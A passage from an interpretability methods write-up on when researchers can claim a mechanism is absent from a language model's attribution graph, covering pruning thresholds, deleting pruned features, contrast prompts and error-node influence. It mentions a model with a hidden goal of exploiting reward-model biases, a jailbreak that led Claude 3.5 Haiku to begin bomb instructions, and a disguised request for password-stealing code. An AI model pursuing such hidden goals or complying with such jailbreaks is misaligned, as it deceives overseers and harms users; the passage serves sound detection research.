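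The test prompts make a hidden goal even harder to find, because they are based on concepts in the prompt and the answer. For the question about soup, the program would probably write test prompts about soup, ingredients and chocolate, but not about reward models. Since the bias features are active in any chat, the program might ignore them or label them something like "(ingredient) related".

In a smaller test with 49 states, swapping the automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 states. Swapping features chosen by influence did so for at most 6, even when they had up to 2.9 times as much influence as the automatic groups. This may be partly because many high-influence features have general effects, such as making the model name a city, so swapping them doesn't change which city it names. Influence also determined which features the program received. Researchers could run the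 same program on the pruned features, which would at least give those features labels.

### Checks before claiming that a mechanism is absent

Researchers can make a narrower claim that others can test, rather than claim that a mechanism is absent. For example, they could say that no single pruned feature changes the answer's lead by more than 0.1 compared with a given contrast prompt, and that the answer stays the same when they delete all the pruned features.

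The easiest check is to prune the graph again at several thresholds and see whether the explanation changes. This won't help if researchers have misunderstood what the features mean. According to Ameisen and colleagues, labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. A hidden mechanism could therefore run through a feature whose label sounds harmless.

Another check is to delete all the pruned features from the original model at once. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues allows this for models with open transcoders, because it can set features to any value. If the answer changes, the graph is incomplete. If it doesn't, the effects of the deleted features may have cancelled out. Deleting random halves of the pruned features can reveal simple cases. When one pruned feature keeps another from changing the answer, each random half has a one in four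 chance of removing only the first, so ten random halves will reveal this about 94 per cent of the time. Cancellation among many features may require the adversarial search that Bushnaq and colleagues used.

These experiments should let the attention patterns respond. In a study of a prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to give instructions for making a bomb, researchers strengthened the model's "harmful request" features, and it refused only when they let the attention patterns change. With frozen attention, they might have concluded that these features could not make the model refuse.

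The contrast prompt should remove the suspected cause and change as little else as possible. Comparing two chats on different subjects would be a poor way to find the reward-model goal, because the bias features are active in both. Comparing the same question with and without the chat format revealed these features.

Finally, researchers should report the share of influence that comes from error nodes, both for the full graph and for the tokens where they expect the mechanism to start. If most of the nodes on those tokens are error nodes, as with the disguised request for password-stealing code, a missing feature there is almost no evidence that the mechanism is absent.
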